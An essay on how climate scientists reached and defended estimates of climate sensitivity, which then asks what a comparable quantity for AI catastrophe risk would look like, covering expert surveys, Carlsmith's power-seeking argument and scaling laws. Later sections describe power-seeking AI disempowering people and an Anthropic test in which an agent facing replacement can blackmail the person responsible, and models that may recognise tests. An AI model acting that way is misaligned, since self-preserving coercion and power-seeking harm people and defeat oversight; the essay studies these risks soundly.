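They also stopped counting the sensitivities of climate models as separate evidence, which earlier reports had done. The models had already contributed to the other lines of evidence, so counting their sensitivities too would have used the same information twice. Many models share code, and modelling groups sometimes retune or discard a version with an odd result, so thirty models provide far fewer than thirty independent estimates. By 2021, the assessed range was narrowing, but the models' range had widened from 2.1–4.7°C in the previous generation to 1.8–5.6°C in the newest.

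The IPCC decided against a further allowance for unknown errors because it had already added some uncertainty to individual lines of evidence and thought it improbable that all the lines were biased together.

The IPCC result shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the 2020 one. Piers Forster led the IPCC chapter and was also one of the 2020 assessment's 25 authors, and the chapter cites the 2020 calculation to support its own upper limit. The two assessments also share some evidence. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* (2024) points out that in both assessments, temperatures from ancient climates contributed to the strongest case against high sensitivity, directly in 2020 and through emergent constraints in 2021.

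### When does agreement indicate knowledge?

Scientists can agree for bad reasons. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller describes how leading American geneticists issued a joint report on radiation in 1956 and hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Anyone outside the group who read only the report would have taken their agreement for knowledge.

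Miller argues that an outsider may infer knowledge from agreement when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposes three conditions, which a group can meet to varying degrees: its members share standards of evidence and basic concepts, varied lines of evidence appear to agree, and the group is socially diverse.

For much of its history, the old range of 1.5–4.5°C had few shared standards behind it. If van der Sluijs and colleagues were right, people could agree on the numbers partly because they didn't have to agree on what the numbers meant. The 2020 team did much better, using one definition of S, one set of equations and an explicit method for combining the evidence. The team did not agree on a single prior, but it published the results under both, so readers can see how much the disagreement matters, which the geneticists of 1956 did not let their readers do.

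The varied evidence is the strongest part of the case. It also helps show how much the 25 signatures are worth. Miller discusses Alvin Goldman's argument that a second opinion adds weight only if the person formed it at least partly independently, so a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion. On that view, 25 people who spent four years in discussion count for much less than 25 separate opinions. Miller objects that groups can divide up the work and correct one another, and so reach better-grounded conclusions than individuals working alone. His objection fits climate sensitivity well, since hardly anyone could have judged all of the evidence alone. But the support then comes from the fact that the evidence from clouds, thermometers and ice cores is subject to separate errors, and another 25 signatures would hardly strengthen it.

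The assessment is most open to criticism on the diversity of its authors. Aviezer Tucker, another philosopher whom Miller discusses, thinks agreement is telling when a large group reaches it freely and its members have no common interest or bias that could explain it. Miriam Solomon had already argued that different biases can lead different people to the same mistake. Tucker thinks that improbable, but Miller finds his objections unconvincing. The 25 authors came from several disciplines and worked in nine countries, but about two-thirds of them were based in the United States or Britain. Their views on sensitivity also probably varied less than those at Ringberg. Lewis, who had spoken at the workshop, was not an author and later redid the calculation with different choices.

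## What happens when the estimate is challenged?

Lewis redid the 2020 calculation by Sherwood and colleagues and got a median climate sensitivity of 2.2°C instead of 3.1°C. His is one of several attempts to move the estimate well away from 3°C, and enough time has passed to see how some of the older ones turned out.

### An iris over the Pacific

The best-known case for low climate sensitivity came from Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Does the Earth Have an Adaptive Infrared Iris?* (2001), Lindzen and two NASA colleagues studied 20 months of images from a Japanese weather satellite above the western Pacific. They found that the area of high, thin cloud, relative to the area of the storms that produced it, fell by about 22% for each degree that the sea beneath the clouds was warmer. If such cloud shrank in a warmer world, the tropics would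 let more heat escape, like the iris of an eye opening.

The stakes were high. Replacing the 0.20 for storm clouds in the 2020 sum with Lindzen's value, about ten times as large, gives:

λ = 1.30 − 0.20 + 2.0 = 3.1

S = 4.0 / 3.1 = 1.3°C

Within about a year, other researchers had checked both steps of the argument. Dennis Hartmann and Marc Michelsen, at the University of Washington, found that much of the pattern came from cloud over the cooler subtropical ocean, far from the tropical storms. Whenever such cloud appeared, it increased the total cloud area and lowered the average temperature of the sea under the cloud. A larger cloud area would therefore coincide with a lower temperature even if no storm cloud ever shrank.

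Bing Lin and colleagues at NASA tested the effect of losing the clouds using CERES (Clouds and the Earth's Radiant Energy System), a set of satellite instruments that measure the sunlight Earth reflects and the heat it emits. They found that the clouds were much brighter than Lindzen's team had assumed. Shrinking them would let in slightly more energy as sunlight than it let out as heat, so the iris would weakly amplify warming.

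Lindzen disputed these findings in print. In 2009 he and Yong-Sang Choi tried another approach, comparing changes in tropical sea temperature with changes in the energy leaving the tropics. Kevin Trenberth and colleagues showed that the result depended heavily on the start and end dates the pair had picked for each warm or cool spell. Lindzen later acknowledged mistakes in how they had handled the satellite data.

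The critics' measurements undermined the claim that storm clouds shrink a lot, which Lindzen's case for a low sensitivity depended on. They didn't rule out shrinking altogether, and the clouds may well shrink a little.

### A volcano tests water vapour

Water vapour matters more than storm clouds because it is the largest amplifying feedback. In 1990, Lindzen suggested that warming might dry the upper air in the tropics, which would reverse the feedback. In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and spread reflective droplets through the stratosphere. Early the next year, Hansen's team forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree, and it cooled by roughly that much.

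In *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002), Brian Soden and colleagues used the cooling to test the water vapour feedback. If the feedback works as it does in climate models, cooler air should hold less vapour, and the weaker greenhouse effect should deepen the cooling. The drying recorded by satellites closely matched the drying in the team's climate model. When the team switched off the feedback, the model cooled less than the real atmosphere had.

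The test was imperfect because an El Niño was warming the Pacific at the time, and the researchers had to estimate and subtract its effect. The eruption is also fairly weak evidence about ECS as a whole, since most of the droplets fell out within a few years, long before the deep ocean could respond. But it was a good test of how the model handled water vapour, because the model could easily have failed.

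### Half a watt between Lewis and the 2020 team

Lewis's challenge is harder to settle, partly because he accepted much of the work he was criticising. In *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), he kept the 2020 team's equations and its definition of S. He objected to how the team had calculated some probabilities, and he replaced its prior with one derived mathematically from the data and equations. With the team's own inputs, these changes hardly moved the median. It fell to 2.2°C, with a likely range of 1.8–2.7°C, almost entirely because he used different inputs, including weaker cooling from aerosols, a smaller pattern effect and less amplification by low clouds.

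The gap looks smaller in terms of λ, which is 1.3 watts per square metre per degree for the 2020 team and 1.8 (4.0 / 2.2) for Lewis. The difference of about 0.5 is not much more than one standard deviation of the process evidence, and several modest changes can add up to that.

Some of Lewis's choices have reasonable support. Studies of when and where the planet warmed also suggest that the highest estimates of aerosol cooling are too high. But a reanalysis deserves some suspicion when most of its new inputs shift the result in the same direction, and later estimates have not moved towards his. Even Cooper and colleagues, with their lower ice-age estimate, arrived at 2.9°C.

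### The Energy Department's report

Lewis's estimate entered American politics in 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five authors known for doubting mainstream climate assessments, including Judith Curry, Lewis's co-author on the 2018 estimate. Their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, appeared that July. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to withdraw the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases, its 2009 finding that they endanger the public.

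The five made a fairly narrow claim about climate sensitivity. They accepted that the IPCC had been right to lower the top of its likely range to 4°C, but thought it less justified in raising the bottom to 2.5°C. They wrote that newer evidence put the bottom at around 1.8°C. That figure is the bottom of Lewis's range. His paper is legitimate evidence, but it is one reanalysis, and a summary of the evidence since 2021 would also have to weigh results that point higher.

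More than 85 scientists responded in September with a review of over 400 pages, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp. They accused the group of citing research selectively and misrepresenting it, and judged the report unfit to inform policy. They criticised the whole report, including its treatment of extreme weather, sea level and agriculture.

Meanwhile two advocacy organizations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had sued. They argued that the department had set up the group in secret and broken the law on federal advisory committees. Wright disbanded the group in early September, while the suit was still pending.

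The lawsuit was about who may advise a government and how openly, and the proposal to withdraw the 2009 finding was about what the law requires. Neither affects whether the pattern effect is 0.5 or smaller, and the group's end neither strengthened nor weakened Lewis's calculation. His estimate of 2.2°C per doubling would not settle the policy either, because that is still a lot of warming.

### Models that ran hot

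The opposite challenge, that the estimate was too low, began with the newest generation of climate models. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) lists 37 of them. Their average sensitivity is about 3.7°C, and six are above 5°C. Much of the increase over older models came from clouds outside the tropics, which restrained warming less in the newer models.

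Earlier IPCC reports had taken the spread of model projections largely at face value. If the IPCC had done so again in 2021, its warming forecasts would have jumped. Boardman and colleagues note that the most sensitive models pass 2°C of warming even when emissions fall steeply. The IPCC instead adjusted its projections to fit observed warming and its own assessed ranges for ECS and TCR. It kept the hot models to explore improbable but very damaging outcomes.

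The hot models could be tested independently of the familiar estimate of sensitivity. That is the best reply to the old complaint about anchoring, since setting these models aside could otherwise look like throwing out inconvenient results to protect the estimate. Jiang Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5°C, under ice-age conditions. The simulated world cooled by more than 11°C, while estimates from physical traces put the cooling at about 3 to 7°C.

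The following year Zhu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the model's clouds. The code contained an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals. When they removed it and calculated the cloud processes in shorter time steps, most of the excess cooling went away, and sensitivity dropped to about 4°C. Few disputes about climate sensitivity are resolved this clearly. Resolving this one required an independent test, a failure too large to explain away, and researchers who could inspect and change the code.

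### Hansen's case for 4.5°C

Hansen has argued for a high value on other grounds. In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), he and his colleagues took the ice-age cooling to be 7°C, where Sherwood and colleagues used 5°C. They also counted only about 5.8 watts per square metre of forcing, compared with 8.43 in the 2020 assessment, partly because they treated changes in dust as a feedback. The simple formula that gave 2.4°C with the 2020 inputs then gives twice as much:

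4.0 × 7 / 5.8 = 4.8°C

Readers can see that the two teams disagree about how much the planet cooled during the ice age and how to treat dust. Better measurements could settle the amount of cooling, but the treatment of dust is partly a matter of definition. Counting dust as a feedback also requires assuming that it would respond to future warming much as it did to the ice age.

*Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), by Hansen and another group of colleagues, adds an argument from recent satellite data and estimates sensitivity at 4.5°C. Earth has been reflecting less sunlight. Cleaner shipping fuel explains some of this, because ships now emit less of the sulphur that brightens clouds. Hansen and colleagues attribute most of the rest to cloud cover shrinking as the planet warms, a feedback that raises sensitivity. They also think aerosols offset more of the past warming than the IPCC estimates,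 which would explain why a sensitive planet has warmed only moderately so far.

The weak point is the inference that the loss of reflected sunlight must be a feedback if cuts in shipping pollution don't explain it. Natural swings in the Pacific and other cuts in pollution also change cloud cover. But the loss is real, and it is now central to the most active dispute in the field.

### A planet gaining heat too quickly

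*State of CERES* (Loeb, 2026) compares the first ten years of the CERES record with the latest ten. The figures are in watts per square metre.

| | March 2000 – February 2010 | March 2016 – February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed | 240.73 | 242.12 | +1.39 |
| Heat sent to space | 240.20 | 240.87 | +0.67 |
| Energy imbalance | 0.53 | 1.25 | +0.72 |

A warmer Earth sends more heat to space, as expected, but the increase in the sunlight it absorbs is surprisingly large. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Why is Earth’s Energy Imbalance Growing?* attributes this increase mostly to less ice near the poles and fewer clouds.

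In March 2026 about 45 researchers met at Ringberg Castle, where the 2020 assessment began, to discuss whether the growth in Earth's energy imbalance was real and whether they understood it. They largely agreed that it was real, and put it at 0.3 to 0.5 watts per square metre per decade for 2005–2024. Ocean measurements alone give the lower figure and satellites give one near the upper, but the two agree within their errors.

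They were much less sure of the explanation. According to Loeb, the forcing has grown at about the same rate as the imbalance, and the basic energy balance shows why that is awkward:

growth in imbalance = growth in forcing − λ × rate of warming

*How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world has recently been warming by 0.27°C per decade. If λ is 1.3, that warming should make the Earth shed an extra 0.35 watts each decade, so the imbalance should grow much more slowly than the forcing. If the two really grow at the same rate, the extra heat shed must be close to zero, and so must λ. The workshop's participants thought this could mean that ECS is two or three times as high as in the models.

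Hardly anyone seems ready to conclude that. Bjorn Stevens, who hosted the meeting, told the room that something had to be wrong, since the planet wasn't exploding, as von Brackel (2026), in *Die Beschleunigung*, reports. Loeb's slides list five candidate explanations with a number beside each, apparently a tally of support:

- **Estimates of forcing are too small, especially for aerosols:** 12
- **Sea temperatures have followed an unusual pattern:** 8
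- **ECS is higher than scientists thought:** 5
- **The theory is inadequate:** 5
- **The satellites are wrong:** 0

The participants did allow that satellite error might explain part of the mismatch. The first two explanations would leave ECS roughly where it is.

### Three ways to read the same record

Myhre and colleagues found that almost nothing about a model's sensitivity can be inferred from the overall growth of the imbalance. A sensitive model warms quickly, so it absorbs more sunlight as it loses more ice and cloud, but it also emits more heat. These two changes largely cancel in the total, so the researchers looked at absorbed sunlight and emitted heat separately for 2001–2023.

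Low-sensitivity models showed only weak trends in both. Every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the range consistent with CERES data. For a sensitivity of 2.5°C to fit, the models would have to underestimate the warming effect of declining aerosols by at least half. Myhre and colleagues also considered whether an unusual pattern of sea temperatures could explain the mismatch. When they used simulations with the observed temperatures, a low-sensitivity Norwegian model came closer to the satellite record but still fell well short.

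This evidence weakens Lewis's estimate of 2.2°C but doesn't rule it out. Only six of the 37 models have a sensitivity below 2.5°C, two of those are versions of the same Russian model, and a real planet with a low sensitivity need not behave like any of them. CERES also shows a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any model does, so the models may all be missing something. The paper's title is cautious, with the word "may" in it, but CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a summary from Myhre's own institute, goes further and suggests that weaker warming responses can be ruled out.

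In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) used the average size of Earth's energy imbalance instead of its trend. A more sensitive planet sheds less heat per degree of warming, so it should be further out of balance at any point as it warms. They corrected 30 models for energy lost through flaws in their code, then compared them with the average imbalance measured by satellite for 2001–2025. Models with an ECS of 3 to 5°C fitted best.

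Most of the models still underestimated the trend, with too large an imbalance at the start of the period and too small a one at the end. Bimpiri and colleagues think this points to natural variability or wrongly specified forcing, more than to a sensitivity that is too low. The eastern Pacific was unusually cool early in the record, which favours bright low cloud, and has warmed since. The team also suspected that modellers had put too much volcanic haze into the years after 2014, but they found signs of this in only a few models and dropped it as a general explanation.

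The third approach estimates TCR, the warming at the time CO2 doubles. Two groups reached different answers in the same year. Boardman and colleagues estimated 1.8°C, with a 90% range of 1.3–2.3°C, using an emergent constraint based on the finding that models that warmed more between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 also had a higher TCR.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, got 1.9–2.6°C. They first used a statistical method to remove natural fluctuations from the temperature record, which gave a best estimate of 1.8°C for 1981–2024, the same as Boardman's. The disagreement therefore comes from two further steps and has little to do with the long temperature record.

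Gyuleva and colleagues added the satellite data and gave weight to recent warming. Like Myhre and colleagues, they looked at the split between sunlight and heat in the satellite data, which pointed to a transient climate response (TCR) of about 2.4°C. Temperatures since 2001 alone suggest about 2.0°C, with an upper limit of 2.6°C. Gyuleva and colleagues took the overlap between the temperature and energy ranges and used the recent period to set its upper limit. With the longer record, that limit would have been 2.3°C.

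The satellite evidence is worth taking seriously because, as far as Gyuleva and colleagues know, nobody systematically adjusts climate models to match sunlight and heat separately. Modellers often do adjust them to match past temperatures and the total imbalance, which makes agreement on those less informative.

The overlap between the two estimates is less convincing. Before any filtering, the temperature record gave 1.2–2.2°C and the energy record gave 1.8–3.0°C. The overlap, 1.8–2.2°C, looks more precise than either range, but it is narrow because the estimates conflict. No model matched both records over those periods. When Gyuleva and colleagues filtered the data and used 2001–2024 for both records, one family of models matched both. They call their range an informed guess and acknowledge that a flaw common to all the models could bias it.

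In a review published alongside the paper by Boardman and colleagues, an anonymous referee pointed out a weakness in its method. The study was meant to show whether the record heat of 2023 and 2024 changed the estimate, but it averaged temperatures over 11 years, which diluted the effect of those two. The referee asked for a version without smoothing. The published paper reports that averaging over five years made no significant difference. The referee also objected to treating the IPCC's figures as an independent check, because the IPCC had relied on earlier studies of the same kind.

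For now 1.8°C seems the safer central estimate of TCR, though a higher value looks more likely than it did in 2021. If warming continues at the pace of the past decade or so, the long temperature record will start to support the higher range.

### Arguing over the same numbers

The reason these groups disagree is easy to find. Myhre and colleagues reported that no model reached the imbalance CERES recorded in 2023, while Bimpiri and colleagues reported that some did. Myhre's team plotted one run from each model. Bimpiri's team used all 239 available runs and took its sensitivity values from Myhre's list.

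Lewis could rerun the 2020 calculation because its authors had published their equations and inputs, and Lindzen's critics could count the same clouds he had. In each case both sides meant the same thing by climate sensitivity, or could convert one definition into another. They also accepted roughly the same measurements, and each could check the other's result rather than take it on trust. Some of them have never agreed, but these shared terms and checks turned much of the dispute into narrower questions, such as how bright a cloud is or how cold the ice age was.

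The shared measurements are not guaranteed to continue. CERES instruments fly on four satellites, and NASA expects to end science operations on two of them, Terra in February 2027 and Aqua in September 2027. NASA's *NOAA-20 CERES Instrument Now Primary Source for Observing Heat Budget* treats the loss as minor because a newer satellite is already the main source. A successor instrument, Libera, is due for launch in 2027.

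The new instrument has to operate at the same time as an old one for a while. Bimpiri and colleagues note that the raw satellite figures for the imbalance are off by several watts per square metre, and scientists correct them using ocean measurements. The instruments are good at tracking change, but the difference in readings between two that never operated together would hide a trend of half a watt per decade. Loeb reports no plans for measurements of this kind after Libera. The next-best method lags by about ten years, according to Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is off the charts*, so a gap in the satellite record could leave this dispute open for another decade.

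## What would experts on AI catastrophe have to agree about?

The harm from climate change depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, how much that warms the planet and how badly the warming hurts them. ECS covers only the middle step. Two people can agree that ECS is 3°C while one expects emissions to fall sharply and the other expects them to rise sharply.

In the 1979 report, Charney and colleagues estimated that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing at 4% a year. Growth of 2% would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. Anyone forecasting the temperature in 2050 would have had to assume one of these growth rates, but the group's estimate of 3°C of warming per doubling applied to all of them.

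### Agreement on warming, disagreement on damage

Economists usually estimate damage for a fixed amount of warming, so uncertainty about ECS doesn't affect their answers. They still disagree about damage much more than climate scientists disagree about ECS. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the damage function, the formula that turns warming into lost output, as the most contested part of climate-economy models. In a standard version from 2008, 3°C of warming reduces world output by roughly 2%.

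DICE-2023, a newer model in the same tradition, gives 3.1%. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) breaks that figure down into 1.62% from published studies, 1% for tipping points, and 0.5% that the modellers added by judgement for anything they had missed. Economists who pooled several dozen studies report 7% in The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change*. Newsday reported that a 2024 working paper put the long-run loss much higher, at 20% for each degree.

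Part of the dispute is whether a hot year lowers output briefly or leaves the economy permanently smaller. Small permanent losses add up to a large one over a century. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) reran several studies with the same population, growth and climate inputs. The range narrowed, but the projected loss to the US economy by 2100 still ran from 0.4% to 3.4%, a more than eightfold difference.

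Past growth provides only a weak test of formulas for climate damage. Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, added the damage that various formulas predict to the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts, then compared the results with actual growth. The best formulas removed at most about 6% of the forecast error. The most severe ones implied that some economies would shrink when in fact they did not, though a formula that fails over five years could still be right over a century.

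According to The Regulatory Review's article, an overwhelming majority of economists do agree, less precisely, that the damage from climate change will be large and that inaction will cost significantly more than action. But none of this gives a probability that civilisation will collapse, and neither does agreement on ECS.

### What the AI surveys ask

To answer a typical question about AI catastrophe, an expert has to forecast how the technology will develop, how systems nobody has built will behave, and how governments and companies will respond. The expert also has to decide which outcomes are bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

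The questions are also worded differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different people different versions of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over several rounds and let them see one another's reasoning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power over people against their designers' wishes.

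| Source | Event | Deadline | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | None | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI advances cause the same outcome | 100 years | None | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
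| Grace and colleagues | The long-run effect of AI is "extremely bad", for example extinction | None | AI outperforms people at every task | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | No new AI safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | None | About 5%, later above 10% |

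Some of these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than all of them combined, yet its median was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Medians also exaggerate the difference, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. The mean for loss of control was still higher, but only by about three percentage points.

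The "extremely bad" question should have drawn higher answers, because on most readings it covers at least as many outcomes, and it assumes that very capable AI exists. But the mean was little more than half as high. Respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which probably made them assign more probability to the good ones.

People with less technical training may be far easier to sway. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' typical estimate of existential risk from AI was about 5% in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in the other, which gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly reworded form of the first version. The difference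 between 5% and 50% is weak evidence about the effect of wording, since the audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years later.

In the study by Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" covers much smaller events. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so an AI failure as costly as Katrina would qualify. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds may not match in severity, and that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Someone could, without contradiction, give a catastrophe as they define it a 21.5% chance by 2030 and extinction a chance well under 1%.

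Estimates from prominent people are vaguer still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Neither quotation includes a date or a threshold for catastrophe, so the two men may have different events in mind even though their numbers are similar.

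Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and point out that disempowered people might still be alive and prosperous. Experts could define these outcomes carefully and still disagree about whether such disempowerment is a catastrophe, because that is partly a moral question, which no measurement could settle.

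### Splitting the risk into stages

Climate researchers study emissions, sensitivity and damage separately. The AI counterparts would be how capable systems become, how they then behave, and how well society withstands any misbehaviour. Carlsmith's argument has six premises that fall roughly into these three stages. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Stage | Carlsmith's premises | His estimates | Climate counterpart |
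|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 2070 people can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks. They have strong incentives to do so. | 65% × 80% = 52% | Emissions |
| Behaviour | Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 40% × 65% = 26% | Sensitivity |
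| Society | The power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. This is an existential catastrophe. | 40% × 95% = 38% | Damage |

Multiplying the three stages gives his overall estimate:

0.52 × 0.26 × 0.38 = 0.05, or 5%

Several researchers who reviewed a draft gave their own estimates for the same premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also put the premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Grouping all their answers into the same stages shows where they disagree.

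| Forecaster | Capability | Behaviour | Society | Product | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 52% | 26% | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 24% | 8% | 23% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 69% | 68% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 72% | 15% | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The superforecasters and Kokotajlo almost agree about capability, but their answers differ by a factor of four to five on behaviour and more than 40 on society. Part of the gap on society concerns values, because the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, while Kokotajlo gave 98%. One reviewer, whose overall estimate was 0.00002%, was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build such systems. He disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether safe systems would be much harder to build, which he gave a 0.1% chance,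 and about whether misbehaviour would end in permanent disempowerment.

So the split is useful for locating disagreements but less reliable for calculating the risk. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, yet his overall answer was 65%. The superforecasters' overall answer was five times their product, although the product of a group's medians need not equal its median overall answer. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises as true when they judge the later ones, and that adding premises tends to push the product down. A catastrophe could also happen without all six being true. Carlsmith's own result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values, and he did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a proper forecast.

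Better wording would fix some of this. For instance, people could check afterwards whether damage had reached Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns his premises into a set of related claims, so that researchers can look for evidence on each one.

The stages also affect one another, which is a deeper problem. Carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and nobody can redesign the atmosphere to have a larger λ. But AI developers can change how their systems behave, and they will probably try harder after an alarming failure. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, but notes that people will have less time to learn from them if capabilities improve very quickly. An estimate of how AI behaves, or of how well society copes, therefore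 depends on how fast the systems became capable and what went wrong along the way.

The chain also covers only one route to disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and a gradual loss of control. A terrorist could misuse an AI system that does exactly what its user asks, so the behaviour stage would need a different question. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any single formula for all routes. They propose thinking about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure, so nobody can yet calculate the gap.

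### Candidates for a narrower quantity

Experts might do better to start with one quantity from the middle of the chain. To play the role of ECS, it would need a clear definition, a practical way to estimate it, the same meaning across successive generations of AI, and a known connection to catastrophe. Three existing kinds of measurement meet some of these conditions.

| Candidate | Defined? | Measurable? | Stable between generations? | Tied to catastrophe? |
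|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Yes, for a given set of tasks | Yes, but harder for long tasks | Fairly | Weakly, through capability |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, by a statistical procedure | Yes | Fairly | Weakly, through capability |
| Misbehaviour rate in a fixed test | Yes | Yes, unless it is very low | No | More directly, but by an unknown amount |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the best-known measure of task length. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Hours are easy to understand, and the definition doesn't change when a new model appears. But the result depends on the choice of tasks, and requiring success 80% of the time gives a much shorter length. As models improve, the researchers also need longer tasks, and timing people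 on projects that last for weeks is expensive.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. It works somewhat like comparing students who sat different exams by using the questions they had in common. The index can continue after models master the older tests, because newer tests take their place. Its scale is arbitrary, though, and a ten-point rise does not correspond to any particular amount of danger.

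Both measures belong to the capability stage, so they are more like emissions than climate sensitivity. Two experts could agree on a model's task length and index score and still disagree about whether it would ever seek power.

The rate of misbehaviour in a fixed test is closer to what experts disagree about. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published a test in which an AI agent learns that a company plans to replace it. The agent has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Researchers can run such a scenario thousands of times and count the failures, but rare failures are harder to rule out. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

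A falling rate is also hard to interpret. Developers may have made the new model safer in general or trained it to handle that scenario, or the model may have recognised the test. Measuring ocean temperature doesn't have this problem, because the ocean doesn't behave differently when someone measures it. Even an accurate rate would not show how often a model in everyday use gets such an opportunity, or how much harm a failure would do.

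A closer match to ECS would be the rate at which AI systems of a stated capability, trained by a stated method, would seek power without permission if they had a real chance of success. The stated capability would play the same role as doubled carbon dioxide in the definition of ECS. People with opposite views about the pace of AI progress or the competence of governments could then work on the same number. Nobody has measured it, and the obvious experiment would be dangerous because it would give a powerful system a real chance of success.

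## Does AI risk have a counterpart to physical law?

Nobody could measure ECS by experiment either, but scientists could calculate part of it from physics. They could work out the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide and the warming of about 1.2°C it would cause without feedbacks.

Physics fixed the forcing firmly but did not settle the feedbacks, least of all those from clouds. An AI counterpart would therefore need to establish only one part of the problem that firmly, without predicting a catastrophe from a few axioms.

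The forcing calculation was useful for three reasons. People could test it independently, with laboratory instruments and later with satellites. It is stable, because carbon dioxide absorbs the same wavelengths in an ice age as it does today. And it is linked to the outcome people care about, since the energy balance converts watts into degrees. AI researchers have several theories that can be judged by the same standards.

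### Predicting a model's error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its prediction error is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law relates this error to the size of the model and the amount of text:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

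Researchers don't derive the five constants from anything deeper. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final errors, and search for the values that fit best. Jared Kaplan and colleagues made the approach well known in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula above to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

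error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

For their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Making both the model and its training text ten times larger would take about 100 times the computation and lower the error to 1.81.

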